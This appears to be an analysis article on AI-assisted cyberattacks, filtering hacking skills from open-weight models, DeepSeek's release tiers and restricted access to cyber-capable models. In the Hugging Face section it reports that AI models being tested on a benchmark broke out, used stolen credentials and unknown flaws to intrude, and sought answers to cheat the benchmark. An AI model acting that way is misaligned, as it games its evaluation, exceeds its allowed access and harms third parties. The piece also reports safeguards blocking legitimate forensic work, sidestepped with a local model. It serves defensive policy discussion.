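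Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their systems, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attacks had become cheaper mainly because of hacking frameworks such as ARTEX, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The resellers sell access to hosted models without the makers' permission, so some attackers are using closed models too.

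The agency also said that these attackers use no new weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the weaknesses include default or leaked passwords, badly configured cloud systems and poorly protected APIs. An attacker who has the password doesn't have to build an exploit to get in.

So the labs mostly cut skills that these attacks barely used. Tencent's cuts are the most relevant, because ARTEX automates penetration testing, which Tencent left out of Hy4's training. But much of the agents' work was ordinary computer work, such as listing machines, reading configuration files and trying another approach when one failed. A model that can manage a company's servers can do most of that.

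Exploit skills will probably matter more later. If organisations change their leaked passwords and close the exposed systems, attackers will need real flaws to get in, and a model that is worse at exploiting them will be less useful. The NCSC also expects the attackers' tools to change. They are now noisy and easy to detect, but it warned that future versions might be built for stealth.

### The old weights are still there

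An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can use another model. The weights of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and the Hy4 preview were all public by the end of the summer, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) listed DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash among the open releases of October. Copies of all these models will keep working whatever their makers do next.

The tools will remain available too. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, iTnews reported.

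Attackers can choose among models, so what matters to them is the best one they can get. On Moonshot's in-house exploitation test, the cuts seem to have lowered K3.1 Pro's result from 19 tasks to 17, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 18. The best result available to attackers therefore fell by one task, not two.

If Moonshot's ExploitBench figures are right, K3.1 Pro gave attackers a better tool for browser exploits than GLM-5.3, even with the cuts. Filtering can slow the growth of attackers' abilities, but it can't remove skills from earlier open models.

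The older models will gradually become less useful compared with newer ones. That could take a long time for the attacks the NCSC described, because an old model can find an exposed password. It would happen sooner for attacks on well-maintained software such as Chrome, because Google keeps adding protections that attackers have to get around.

Attackers can also alter the models they have. The NCSC found that Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models instead of developing their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Experiments on small models suggest that such retraining can restore much of what a filter left out, although no one has shown this for K3.1 Pro.

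### Does one lab that doesn't filter undo the effect?

An attacker who can use any open model needs only one unfiltered alternative of similar quality and price. DeepSeek is the obvious candidate. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (2026) reports that in November, Vals, a company that evaluates AI, found a DeepSeek model only slightly worse at hacking networks than Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model with restricted access.

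DeepSeek has since made its release rules stricter. Its policy of 3 December covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts each new model into one of three tiers for each risk, as 刘 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

| Tier | Ability in the area of risk | Rule for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed after the usual safety tests |
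| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Needs further risk analysis, strict precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to the leading closed models or better | Not allowed unless the analysis documents a margin of safety |

DeepSeek says it will test models without the filters that protect its online service, which is sensible for open models because downloaded weights don't come with those filters. A harder test would also involve retraining the model for hacking first, as determined attackers might, but the reports on the policy don't mention this.

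If a model is too risky, DeepSeek may delay it, release a different version or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The last option could mean cuts like Moonshot's. But in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that the company would open even its most powerful models, according to АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*.

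The limits depend on how good the strongest open model is at hacking. Suppose Z.AI publishes a much better one. A DeepSeek model slightly below it would then be in L1, although the same model would have needed special approval a week earlier. But when Moonshot publishes a filtered model instead of an unfiltered one, the strongest open model is weaker than it would have been. DeepSeek's next release is then more likely to need approval, even if the two labs never discuss it.

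The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, product and other teams, and it can invite outside experts. As far as the published account shows, it reports to no outside body, and the company records the margin of safety internally. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether AI companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has an L3 model that it very much wants to publish.

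### When a delay would help

Slower growth in open models' hacking abilities helps only if defenders use the extra time. Suppose a hospital needs eight months to replace an old records server, and a closed model can now break into servers of that kind. If open models catch up in six months, anyone can use them to attack the server for the last two. If filtering delays open models by three months, the hospital finishes in time.

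David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on, Martin reported. If Chismon is right, a delay would probably help more now than later, because it would postpone some attacks until those defences are better.

Newer models also have offensive abilities worth delaying. In December, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy is better protected than The Last Ones, the network that K3 attacked in July, and has no deliberately planted attack route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

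The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But if open models trail by the usual 4 to 7 months, anyone could have a model with this ability in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, the NCSC's advice includes fixing flaws within hours instead of days and disconnecting old systems that nobody can update.

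Filtering might not delay this ability by much, because the ability depends heavily on reliability over long tasks, which every lab is trying to improve for ordinary customers. A delay is more likely for specialised exploits, provided that the leading open labs all filter or that the one furthest ahead does. It also depends on closed models being too expensive or too unreliable for attackers to use through resellers. The delay would be shorter for a government agency that can afford to retrain a model than for a criminal who uses it as downloaded.

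### What defenders lose

ARTEX and the five similar frameworks that the NCSC, Britain's cyber agency, named all began as tools for testing security. Lawful testers still need what these tools do. The NCSC itself recommends penetration testing, where appropriate, to find flaws in systems connected to the internet, but Tencent left this activity out of its model's training.

A security company hired to test a hospital would presumably find Hy4 less useful than a model without the cuts. The company's staff can do part of the work themselves, but a small organisation that hoped to use a cheap model instead of hiring testers doesn't have that option.

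However, most basic defence needs little offensive skill. The NCSC's eight-point plan also includes listing all the systems an organisation owns, removing public access where it isn't needed, keeping detailed logs, limiting how many requests an account can make, and planting fake credentials that trigger an alert when someone uses them. A filtered model can help with all of these. It can also search old code for a forgotten password, which doesn't require an exploit.

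That supports part of Moonshot's argument, reported by The Indian Express, that open weights help organisations secure neglected old software. The NCSC says attackers can now use AI to find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years. A defender with a similar model can look for the key first. The argument is weaker for flaws that someone must exploit to show they are real.

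Defenders can switch to an unfiltered model, as attackers can, but they must follow more rules. For instance, the US Department of Homeland Security has issued an order restricting DeepSeek and its models in purchases by civilian federal agencies, according to Brand and Lambert. Agencies that obey the order have one fewer option than their attackers.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, running thousands of actions over a weekend. They entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and reached several of the company's internal clusters. Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort through warnings.

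Hugging Face then wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in the logs left its systems. The analysis took hours instead of the days that Hugging Face said it would usually take.

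Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The case is a strong argument for open weights but a weaker one against filtering. GLM-5.2 completed none of the 41 attacks on ExploitBench, yet it worked out what the intruders had done. It is easier to recognise an exploit in a log than to build one. A filtered model might therefore do this work quite well, as long as its training still covered attacks well enough for it to recognise them. Of the three new models, Hy4 would be the most doubtful choice for this work, because Tencent also left out reverse engineering, which investigators often need.

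Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it. OpenAI later disclosed that the attack came from its models, which it was testing on the ExploitGym benchmark. The models got internet access, then used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face and look for answers that would let them cheat on the benchmark. So in this case the open Chinese model helped the defenders, while the attacking models came from a laboratory that controlled access to its models.

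### Keeping the skill and limiting who gets it

American labs have mostly left the hacking skill in their models and restricted who can use it. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and its latest release offers one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's November launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to a limited group but makes its general models available to the public.

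The table compares this with what Moonshot did.

| | Cut the skill and publish the weights | Keep the skill and limit access |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse after release | The maker can't stop it | The maker can block users it detects |
| Small defenders | Need no approval, but need large machines or a hosting company | Need no machines, but need approval for the full version |
| Dependence on the maker | Low once they have a copy | High |
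| Outside checking | Anyone with enough computing power can test the model | The maker decides who tests the full version |

Limiting access to a model has a clear advantage in preventing misuse, because the maker can respond to an attack it hadn't foreseen. Moonshot, by contrast, had to predict in October what hackers might do with K3.1 Pro for years to come. But a maker can block only the misuse it notices, and criminals can buy access from the illegal resellers that the NCSC described. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that a company can see only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being monitored.

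Restrictions also protect less when a free model is almost as good. If DeepSeek's model is close to Daybreak at hacking networks, keeping Daybreak from criminals does little to prevent such attacks. Restrictions make more difference for browser exploits, where GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of K3.1 Pro, according to Moonshot's own figures.

Access rules don't cover the developer's own work either, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed. A model with less hacking skill would have been less dangerous there, but properly sealing the test environment would have been the more direct fix.

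The two approaches create different obstacles for small defenders. A security company has a good chance of qualifying for Mythos, but a hospital with two IT staff is not a cybersecurity organisation, though it might hire one that has access. The hospital can download K3.1 Pro without permission, but the model is so large that the hospital would probably have to pay a company to host it. Its data would then leave its own systems, so the hospital would lose one of the benefits that Hugging Face had.

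Dependence on a model's maker matters most in an emergency. Hugging Face discovered in the middle of an investigation that the hosted models wouldn't do what it needed. Approved access to a less restricted version might have avoided this, but only if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, and the maker could still change the terms or withdraw the model later. A downloaded copy keeps working, but its owner still depends on Moonshot, and perhaps on China's export rules, for a better one.

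Outsiders can check open models more easily than closed ones. Researchers who doubt Moonshot's scores can run K3.1 Pro themselves, retrain it and publish what they find without Moonshot's permission. They need an invitation to test the strongest American systems. Ding and Anderson reported that Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government, has let a select group of organisations test the cyber abilities of its most advanced models. Those testers can learn a great deal, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, but everyone else has to trust what they and Anthropic choose to publish.

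A lab can also combine the two approaches. Moonshot could publish the filtered K3.1 Pro for everyone and offer the unfiltered version to security companies it has checked, running it on its own servers. Those companies would get back some of the skill they lost, and nobody could download the unfiltered version. Alibaba has both removed offensive material from Qwen4-Max and kept the weights private. That gives more protection against misuse, but since Alibaba already controls access, it could have kept the full skill for approved defenders.
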